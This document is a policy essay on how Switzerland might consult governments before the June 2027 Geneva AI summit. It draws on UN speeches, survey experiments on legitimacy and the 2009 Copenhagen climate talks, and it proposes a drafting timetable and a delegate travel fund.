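A host cannot rely on output legitimacy alone, since it has to choose a process before anyone knows the results. The all-affected principle is a good reason to listen widely, but it would be a poor rule for deciding who may block a clause. Buchanan and Keohane's standard seems the most useful for a summit because a host can check most of it in advance. It is also stricter than it may appear, because it requires a reason for rejecting any feasible alternative that might have done better. If the two governments could easily have brought six more states into the drafting group without losing much time, they would need to justify leaving them out.

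### What governments claimed at the UN in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive "standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". She added that this century's technological changes must not reproduce earlier economic imbalances, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

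Leaders made similar claims in the General Assembly that week. President João Lourenço of Angola said that the voice of Africans "must be heard" in strategic decisions, including those on AI governance. Kenya has gone further and called for developing countries to be "co-authors, not mere rule-takers", according to *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, which does not date the remark. A good questionnaire from the host might satisfy Angola's demand, but it would not satisfy Kenya's demand for co-drafting. Where Wagner's demand falls between the two depends on what she would consider adequate.

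Other leaders were more concerned with results. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules from elsewhere. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, feared that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, did object to process, but his complaint was that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reported Lee's and Lula's speeches in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

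AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Not all of these speakers wanted a larger say in the rules for AI. President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That position is popular and requires little of China until other states ask to help write the rules for Chinese developers.

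The speeches are good evidence that many governments consider the present arrangements unfair, but the speakers did not identify a text that would have been different if Congo or Angola had helped write it. The complaint persisted in November, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that developing countries had little influence over technologies that would increasingly shape their economies, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*.

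### What survey experiments found

Researchers have tested whether citizens care more about how an international body works or about what it achieves. Dellmuth and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in late 2016, with about 5,700 people: 1,586 in Germany, 1,393 in the United States, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. They randomly assigned people to groups, most of which read one favourable sentence about a body, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything.

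Each person answered questions about the UN's work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The table shows the average rise in confidence over the control group for all three together.

| Quality described in the sentence | Procedure or results | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
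| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant. The three sentences about procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points on average and the three about results by 0.43, so neither kind clearly mattered more. Half a point on this scale is about the difference between people's confidence in the Security Council and in the IMF when they had read nothing. The researchers think a single sentence has less effect than years of experience with an institution.

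An equal say, the quality closest to what Wagner and Lourenço asked for, had the smallest effect. The effect was not significant for any of the three bodies taken separately, although real effects are harder to detect in the smaller groups. Five of the six sentences about the IMF had significant effects, compared with two about the Security Council and none about climate change.

One possible explanation is that people judge a body more strictly when it has more power over states. The IMF can attach conditions to a loan, while the UN climate convention has very little such power. An AI summit has even less, so most citizens may not care how its declaration came about until the declaration affects them. But the survey took place less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement, when many people may already have had firm opinions about climate talks.

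*Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance* (Bernauer and Gampfer, 2013) reports experiments on who should attend climate talks. Including civil society raised public support, and excluding it lowered support. Changing an existing practice had a stronger effect than the practice itself. People favoured environmental groups and scientific institutions, but not businesses. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013), which also uses experiments, concludes that making the talks "leaner" by excluding civil society would hurt governments in democracies. If governments react as citizens do, closing a previously open meeting should anger them more than never having opened it.

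The number of countries in an agreement also matters to the public. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, a large survey experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, found more support for climate agreements that covered more countries, cost less and shared the costs fairly. The New Delhi declaration had broad coverage, with 90 endorsing states, but a state can endorse a text without having helped write it.

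Other evidence suggests that people care mostly about getting what they want. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness and political support* cites a large set of experiments by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, in which a favourable outcome did much more than a fair procedure to make people accept a decision. Dellmuth and colleagues could not have found this, because they never told people that they had personally won or lost.

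All of these experiments measure citizens' views. A citizen who has read one sentence about the IMF is in a very different position from a minister with a draft, a lawyer and instructions from the cabinet. In *Explaining elite perceptions of legitimacy in global governance*, Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg (2021) came closer to the people a host deals with by surveying 860 elite members in several countries. But they drew them from several sectors, and a survey of existing opinions can't isolate causes the way an experiment can. The experiments are therefore weak evidence on whether Kenya would endorse a text. They are more useful for predicting how the public would receive a text that Kenya had endorsed, though nobody has run the largest of them in Kenya or on AI.

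Citizens' views of the process probably also depend on what their government tells them about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2020), in *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations*, tested messages about five international bodies on almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the bodies themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. If a government says that nobody listened to it, a host that praises its own consultation is therefore unlikely to convince that country's public.

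### The leaked draft in Copenhagen

The 2009 UN climate conference in Copenhagen shows how governments can react to a process they distrust. On 8 December, the second day, the Guardian published a draft agreement that the Danish hosts had shared with a few countries, including Britain and the United States. According to an analysis by developing countries, the draft would have allowed people in rich countries to emit 2.67 tonnes of carbon each in 2050, and everyone else 1.44 tonnes. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the G77 and China, said the text robbed developing countries of their fair share of the atmosphere.

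Yvo de Boer, the UN's climate chief, replied that the draft was an informal paper the hosts had given to several people for consultation. That was probably true, and hosts often show a rough draft to a few governments before sending it to everyone. But most delegations learned of this consultation from a newspaper, so they had reason to wonder what else they had not seen.

The damage became clear in the second week. Heads of government were arriving and the official texts were still full of disputed passages, so the Danish presidency tried to introduce its own compromise. Developing countries objected, and the Danes gave up. On the last day, leaders and officials from fewer than thirty countries wrote the Copenhagen Accord, and President Obama settled the main disputes with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The Danish prime minister then gave the other delegations an hour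 to consider the accord. Several rejected it, including Tuvalu, Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela. The conference decided by consensus, so it could only take note of the accord, not adopt it.

The conference would probably have failed even without the leak. Leaders meeting in Singapore in mid-November, including the Danish prime minister, had already accepted that Copenhagen would not produce a binding treaty. The US Senate had not passed a climate law, so Obama could promise little. China opposed binding limits on its own emissions and strict international checks. China, India, Brazil and South Africa had also written their own draft in private before the conference, as the Danes had.

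This seems right about the treaty, but the leak may still have prevented the accord's formal adoption. A year later in Cancún, governments adopted most of its main elements, including the limit of 2°C on warming and the goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries, with only Bolivia objecting. Mexico, the host, had held open meetings throughout and repeatedly promised that there was no secret text. The comparison is imperfect because governments also had another year to get used to the accord's contents and expected less from the conference. Still, much of the substance was the same and far fewer governments rejected it, which is hard to explain if governments care only about results.

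An AI summit host can publish a declaration without unanimous support, so a few angry governments could not block it as a few did in Copenhagen. The host could still lose their endorsements and, like the Danes, its ability to propose a compromise in the final week. The host can reduce this risk by telling every government that early drafts exist, who has seen them and when the others will receive one. The Danish draft would have caused less anger if the hosts had announced it a month earlier, although its emissions figures would have been unpopular anyway.

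### Consultation as cover

Critics object that consultation without a vote makes a decision look shared when a few governments have already made it. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made this argument about city planning in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on an eight-rung ladder and put consultation on the fourth rung. She considered it tokenism unless people also had some assurance that officials would act on what they heard.

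*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI summits have the same problem. Civil society groups increasingly get to speak, but governments largely exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. In New Delhi, for instance, India kept them out on the day the prime minister spoke. Critics of the Global Dialogue have made a related complaint about participation without commitments.

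States have more power than the groups Hickok and colleagues write about, because a state can withhold its endorsement. This helps a state only if the host wants its endorsement. If 80 governments have already signed, Togo's refusal may go unnoticed, and the host may still say in its speech that it consulted Togo.

The objection is therefore correct about some consultations. A host can check whether it applies by asking which sentences of the text it is still willing to change. If there are none, it should call the exercise a briefing. The United States and China could reasonably set up their incident line alone, but they could not then circulate the finished rules and claim to have consulted the world. A host should also avoid listing the governments it consulted next to those that endorsed the text. A government that is afraid of being used can agree to take part only if the host publishes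 any objections that government raises.

### Governments that may not speak for their people

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Security Council in September that the most important decisions about AI must be shaped by "governments accountable to the people they serve", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Many governments are not accountable in this way. If a draft clause restricted the use of AI to identify people in crowds, an interior ministry that uses such systems against protesters might ask for an exception. The host would record this as the country's view, though the protesters would have a better claim to be the people affected.

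Democracies have a milder version of the problem. The official who answers may know only what the trade ministry thinks. Counting replies by country also gives people very unequal weight, since India has well over 100,000 times as many inhabitants as Tuvalu. Tuvalu's reply is still useful because the host is asking what Tuvalu needs, but "most governments" may govern only a small share of the world's people.

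Leaving out undemocratic governments would not give their citizens a voice, and many clauses depend on ports, police and networks that those governments control. China is also authoritarian, and nobody proposes writing rules for frontier AI without it. Buchanan and Keohane give special importance to the continuing consent of democratic states. That is sensible when judging whether a text is legitimate, but it would be a bad way to choose whom to consult, since a customs officer in an autocracy may know as much about false declarations as one in a democracy.

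A host can ask each government which ministries, regulators and outside groups it spoke to before replying, and invite civil society to comment separately. If a government's reply conflicts with its citizens' comments, the host should consider both. For the clause on crowds, the host might reject the exception even if twenty interior ministries wanted it, because Buchanan and Keohane's standard also rules out serious violations of human rights.

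### Delay when a risk is urgent

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers of AI were "real and imminent". If he is right, six months of regional meetings could leave people exposed to a risk that a quick agreement would have reduced. States that wanted more time would be exposed too, so saying that the delay was for their benefit does not justify it.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much consultation improves a clause. Suppose the chance of a serious chip-smuggling incident is 4% a year. A clause written by frontier states alone would cut it to 3%, because many ports would ignore the rule. A clause the ports helped write would cut it to 2%. Over three years, the first clause prevents three percentage points of risk. The second starts six months later but prevents two points a year for two and a half years, or five points. Under these assumptions, consultation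 is worthwhile if it takes less than a year and a half.

The result would be different if most of the danger fell in the first six months, or if the ports would have applied the quick clause just as well. The second case is common for commitments that only a few developers and their governments carry out, and the objection is strong in that case.

When the danger is immediate, frontier states can adopt a temporary rule and consult other states while it is in force. The rule should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after six months, unless governments renew it after considering the comments. Otherwise it may become permanent because nobody wants to reopen it. An expiry date presses the drafters to listen, but it also gives a government that dislikes the rule a reason to stall until it lapses. That risk is acceptable for a reporting form, but it may be too great for a ban on releasing a model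 that helps people make biological weapons. It would be safer to keep such a ban in force and set a date for reviewing it.

### Frontier states that walk away

The hardest objection to answer is that consultation has no effect on a state that can leave. Ninety governments could agree on a carefully drafted clause about testing, and the United States could reject it without losing access to any models. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an asymmetry of power, including between a few countries and the rest of the world.

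This is true, but it is not a reason to prefer a club, because a frontier state can leave a club too, and excluding Kenya from the drafting does nothing to keep Washington in. It is a reason for the host to ask frontier states early what they would refuse, so that other governments don't spend months on a clause that has no chance. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that the Council begin with "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. That may be the best available starting point, although an agreement that nobody wants to refuse may require little that governments were not already doing.

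A government can change a text by threatening to leave, but that doesn't make the change fair. Suppose a clause on AI incidents includes a duty to review agents' records. The United States threatens to leave unless that duty is removed, and the other governments give in because the clause would be nearly useless without American companies. Their endorsements would show that they preferred a weaker clause to none. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the clause could still be legitimate if no better one was feasible, but its supporters could not cite the endorsements as proof that everyone thought the terms were just.

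The host could publish a note saying that most governments had supported the review and that it was dropped because one necessary participant objected, without naming that participant. This would make the bargain easier to judge. It might also help later, because American policy could change again with the next president, and a later administration could take up a clause that other governments had already discussed and costed. Without a record, they would have to start again.

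## Planning the consultation for Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland can still keep such a record for the Geneva summit, which opens at the Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 June 2027. As of 4 December 2026, 199 days remain, which is enough time to question every government, circulate two drafts and answer the comments in public. Governments will have longer to reply if the questions go out before the end-of-year holidays.

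### Whom Switzerland has asked so far

In New Delhi in February 2026, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit and urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The next day, Schneider (2026), an ambassador at the Federal Office of Communications, said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that Switzerland had not yet chosen a focus and that many governments were already sharing ideas.

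The best documented consultation was a roundtable in Zürich on 1 April. The conference GenAI Zürich and the foundation ICT4Peace held it at the Swiss government's invitation, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Anyone who could not attend could answer the same five questions online. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises the views of the 42 participants and the 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive.

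Neither published list of names includes anyone from a foreign government. The 54 named respondents to the online form come mostly from companies, universities, foundations and start-ups, and the serving officials at the roundtable were Swiss.

The five questions listed in ICT4Peace (2026) suited a domestic audience. The first asked about Swiss strengths. One of the resulting recommendations is to close Switzerland's gap in certified computing power for regulated industries, which a minister from Fiji would have no reason to put on an international agenda. Capacity-building for smaller states comes last among the five priority areas, although they are not ranked.

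Several respondents wanted developing countries to help design the summit, and some proposed fast-track visas and funding for participants from poorer countries. One respondent argued that Swiss neutrality would be credible only if Switzerland also engaged China.

Other governments have said more than the April documents show. On 6 May the Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop with over 65 participants, including some from governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). At a meeting in Geneva on 8 July, 19 of the 180 people present represented governments, but the Global Network Initiative does not name those governments, and the Swiss foreign ministry was there mainly to preview its preparations. Swiss diplomats have presumably also held many private talks. An outsider still cannot tell whether anyone has asked Gabon or Nepal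 for its views. Switzerland could easily fix this by publishing a list of the governments that have sent ideas.

Switzerland's next opportunity is the Road to Geneva, a series of events before the summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says that these consultations are open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and invites organisers to announce events on the summit website. This should produce more events than a small Swiss team could run, but it also favours places where somebody can pay for a venue. A foundation in Zürich can easily hold an event, but a ministry in Lomé may not be able to. Switzerland could check the list of announced events in January and organise meetings itself in regions that have none. It would have good reason to do so, since *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (La Télé, 2026) reports that the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, named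 the participation of developing countries as one of Switzerland's themes for 2027.

### Whether governments will negotiate a text

On 15 September Rösti told an industry forum in Bern that Switzerland's goal was a joint declaration, which the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates would develop further, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026). In August the Federal Council had mentioned only partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches.

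He also said that Switzerland did not want to negotiate anything unfinished. He may have meant a short text limited to points that are ready for agreement, or a text that a few governments complete before the others see it. The second approach would leave most states with little to do except sign. Blick does not report who will write the draft or when other governments will receive it, so it is unclear how much they can negotiate.

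Switzerland mainly wants ministers responsible for AI to attend, rather than heads of state and government, and will invite the countries that hosted earlier summits (see cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026)). Rösti expects more concrete discussions as a result. Small states can also send a minister more easily than a president. But a digital minister may need the cabinet's approval for a clause on customs or police, which is a reason to finish the text early.

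In early October, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, called for the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. In mid-November the government rejected a first motion on international rules for severe AI risks, although it partly shared the aim (Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026)).

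A few days later the government agreed, without giving reasons, to accept the cross-party motions. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, these would instruct it to work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support a network for independent evaluation. The National Council was to vote next, and under Swiss law a motion binds the government only if both chambers adopt it.

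Gerhard Andrey, one of the motions' sponsors, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government had become interested in the subject after some initial hesitation. He has reason to present the change as a success, but the November decision supports his account. He also wants the world to negotiate rules for the greatest AI risks in Geneva, as it does for large banks in Basel. Other governments may resist that if it requires a new institution, because the co-chairs of the first Global Dialogue found that views on institutions still differ.

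If Switzerland does pursue minimum standards, it has to consult differently. The standards would mainly limit developers in the United States and China, so Switzerland should ask those two governments this winter what they would refuse. Other states could say which languages and uses the tests should cover. Switzerland would also be promoting one of the clauses it is supposed to broker. It could admit this and ask another country's official to chair the talks on that clause.

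### The UN meetings before and after the summit

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the summit. In October the president of the General Assembly appointed UN ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to co-chair it, according to the United Nations.

The co-chairs have to produce more than their predecessors did. The Center on International Cooperation quotes their mandate to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" on priority areas for AI governance. The result will feed into the UN's September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that led to the Dialogue. These understandings should be better evidence of common ground than a summary that the co-chairs write alone, because governments have to agree on them.

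The three meetings could build on each other, with governments setting priorities at the UN and some of them committing to action at the summit. For example, if the talks in New York show that nearly every government wants a reliable contact for AI incidents, states that are ready to act could promise in Geneva to name a contact by a certain date. In September, the UN could invite the rest to join them. The United States was absent from the first Dialogue but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so Geneva may be the better place to ask it for a commitment.

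This division of labour could also go wrong. States that had no part in the Geneva text might resent being presented with it in September as if it were already settled. A government that loses an argument in New York could reopen it in Geneva, where fewer of its opponents may be present.

The more ordinary danger is duplication. The summit's priorities, prosperity and safe use, overlap with the Dialogue's clusters on opportunities and safety, so the same official in Togo may receive two sets of questions about them in one winter. At the May workshop, the Latin American group called the growing number of overlapping meetings a governance problem in itself, the Asian group warned Switzerland not to draw energy away from the UN process, and the Federal Office of Communications said it wanted to avoid duplication.

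Switzerland could start by reading what governments told the UN in 2026 and asking only about what is missing. It could also agree on one shared question with the co-chairs of the UN Dialogue, so that governments can send the same answer to both. South Korea is well placed to help, because it co-chairs the Dialogue and will be invited to Geneva as a former host. Switzerland could also brief delegates in New York, where many should be for several days because the Dialogue takes place back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology.

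Switzerland should start drafting before governments agree on the common understandings. The UN needs them by September, and governments may still be arguing about them in June.

### A schedule counted back from 21 June

The schedule below is an illustration, not a Swiss plan. It assumes that Switzerland wants a short declaration with a few specific commitments.

| Date | Step | Days before the summit |
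|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | Questions go to every government | 192 |
| 22 January 2027 | Deadline for answers | 150 |
| 25 January to 12 February | Regional and online meetings | 147 to 129 |
| 26 February | First draft goes to every government | 115 |
| 9 April | Deadline for comments | 73 |
| 26 April | Switzerland publishes its replies | 56 |
| 3 and 4 May | Second Global Dialogue, New York | 49 and 48 |
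| 14 May | Second draft goes to every government | 38 |
| 7 June | Text closes | 14 |
| 21 June | Summit opens | 0 |

**Closing the text.** A cabinet that meets weekly would have two chances to approve the text before its minister leaves for Geneva. The EU's ambassadors were due to decide during the New Delhi summit, but a small government would find that hard to do.

Switzerland would send the second draft on 14 May, which gives the drafters ten days to take account of the Dialogue. Governments would then have two weeks to comment, until 28 May. That period includes Whit Monday and, at about the same time, Eid al-Adha, so a shorter one could leave them too little time. Switzerland could then call the governments that still object, send the final version on 2 June and use the silence procedure until 7 June.

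If 80 governments made five proposals each, the Swiss team would have 400 to answer. Four officials each answering ten a day would need ten working days, and the schedule allows eleven. A minister who dislikes a reply can look for allies in New York a week later.

**Comments on the first draft.** This stage needs six weeks because Eid al-Fitr and Easter both fall within it and foreign ministries need time to consult other ministries. Governments can still change a whole clause at this point, so shortening this stage would do more harm than shortening any other.

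The team needs about two weeks after the last regional meeting to draft the clauses. It can sort the written answers earlier, but if it writes the clauses before the meetings end, the last regions to meet will be commenting on decisions it has already made. The UN co-chairs had a similar problem with their draft note in 2026.

Three weeks are enough to hold one meeting for each UN regional group. The meetings come after the deadline for answers so that each can deal with points on which that region's governments disagree. The meetings in Asia and the Middle East should come first, because the Lunar New Year falls on 6 February and Ramadan starts about two days later.

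Many offices close for part of late December, so the six weeks include only about four working weeks. A ministry that receives the consultation questions on 11 December can at least decide before the break who will answer them.

### What to cut if time runs short

If Switzerland sends the questions on 15 January, five weeks late, it can still have a first draft on 26 February by giving governments four weeks to answer instead of six, holding all the meetings online within one week instead of three, and drafting in one week instead of two. Governments would then have less chance to react to each other, and the drafters would be tired.

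If the delay were longer, Switzerland would have to shorten the later stages. It could reduce the comment period to four weeks, publish its replies with the revised text two weeks later, and leave a week for final objections. This would take 49 days, so governments would have to receive the first draft by 19 April for the consultation to close on 7 June. The Dialogue would then fall in the middle of the comment period, and some of the officials who should be reading the draft would be in New York.

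After 19 April, it would be better to shorten the declaration than the consultation. Switzerland could keep the clauses governments had already discussed, put the others in a chair's summary and pass them to the United Arab Emirates for 2028. This would fit Rösti's wish not to negotiate anything unfinished. Participants in the May workshop asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each. The register could also list the postponed clauses so the next host would not have to start again.

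### What a travel fund might cost

Suppose Switzerland paid for two delegates from each of 60 states to attend the summit. The assumed cost per person is 3,000 francs, with 1,400 for a flight, 1,200 for four hotel nights and 400 for meals and local travel.

60 states × 2 delegates × 3,000 francs = 360,000 francs

That is 6% of the summit's expected cost, which Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts at roughly 6 million francs. Sixty places would be enough for the 42 African states that did not endorse the New Delhi declaration and 18 small states elsewhere. If the trip cost 4,500 francs on average, for instance because of expensive flights from the Pacific, the total would rise to 540,000 francs, or 9%.

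Under this plan, the delegates would not arrive until two weeks after the text had closed. Instead of paying for two delegates from each state to attend the summit, Switzerland could use the same money to send one to the summit and one to a regional meeting in January or February, when the text would still be a draft. Trips within a region should usually be cheaper. Although sending both delegates to the summit may be better publicity, sending one to the earlier meeting is likely to give the state more influence on the text.

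The summit takes place back-to-back with AI for Good, a yearly conference of the International Telecommunication Union, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). This makes the second trip more worthwhile, because a ministry can attend both events for the price of one flight, although a lone delegate can't follow both programmes if they overlap.

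Swissinfo reports that sponsors and other contributors must not unduly influence the summit. Switzerland should pay for the delegates with public money or through a foundation that has no stake in the text, because if an AI company bought a delegate's ticket, the delegate would look compromised even if the company asked for nothing in return.

Delegates may need a Schengen visa as well as a ticket to enter Switzerland, and an ordinary application can take up to 45 days in difficult cases. Those who need a visa should apply by 7 May, and Switzerland would have to announce the fund well before then.

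### Signs that the process is going wrong

Outsiders can check most of this without confidential papers. A simple test for the list of endorsers is whether any UN regional group endorses at less than half the overall rate. The African group fell below that threshold in Paris, New Delhi and A Coruña, so it deserves attention well before June. Each sign in the table may have a harmless explanation, so it is worth asking the Swiss team before drawing conclusions.

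| Warning sign | Where to check | Why it matters | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions have reached capitals by mid-January | Foreign ministries, summit website | Answers may come too late for the first draft | Switzerland is using governments' replies to the UN |
| Most Road to Geneva events take place in Europe | List of events on the summit website | Other regions have fewer chances to speak | The online events draw officials from everywhere |
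| Capitals have less than four weeks to answer the first draft | Dates on the draft and covering letter | Small ministries cannot consult their regulators | The draft is only a page long |
| A few governments had the draft weeks before the others | Leaks, papers of the Council of the EU | The rest may be commenting on a settled text | Switzerland announced the early talks and who took part |
| The second draft appears but the replies do not | Summit website | Nobody can tell which comments counted | The replies are a few days late |
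| A firm verb becomes "take note" and nobody explains why | Comparison of the two drafts | The text may have lost its only real duty | No government could have kept the original promise |
| Governments first hear of the travel fund after 7 May | Summit website, embassies | Delegates may not get visas in time | Switzerland has set up a fast track for visas |
| The text is still open a week before the summit | Press reports, foreign ministries | Ministers may arrive without approval to endorse | Only one sentence is in dispute |
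| One regional group endorses at less than half the overall rate | List of endorsers, sorted by region | The text or the process may have failed that region | Several governments are waiting for cabinet approval |
| The host counts the governments it consulted as supporters | Closing speech, press releases | Governments that objected appear to have agreed | A press officer made a mistake and corrects it |
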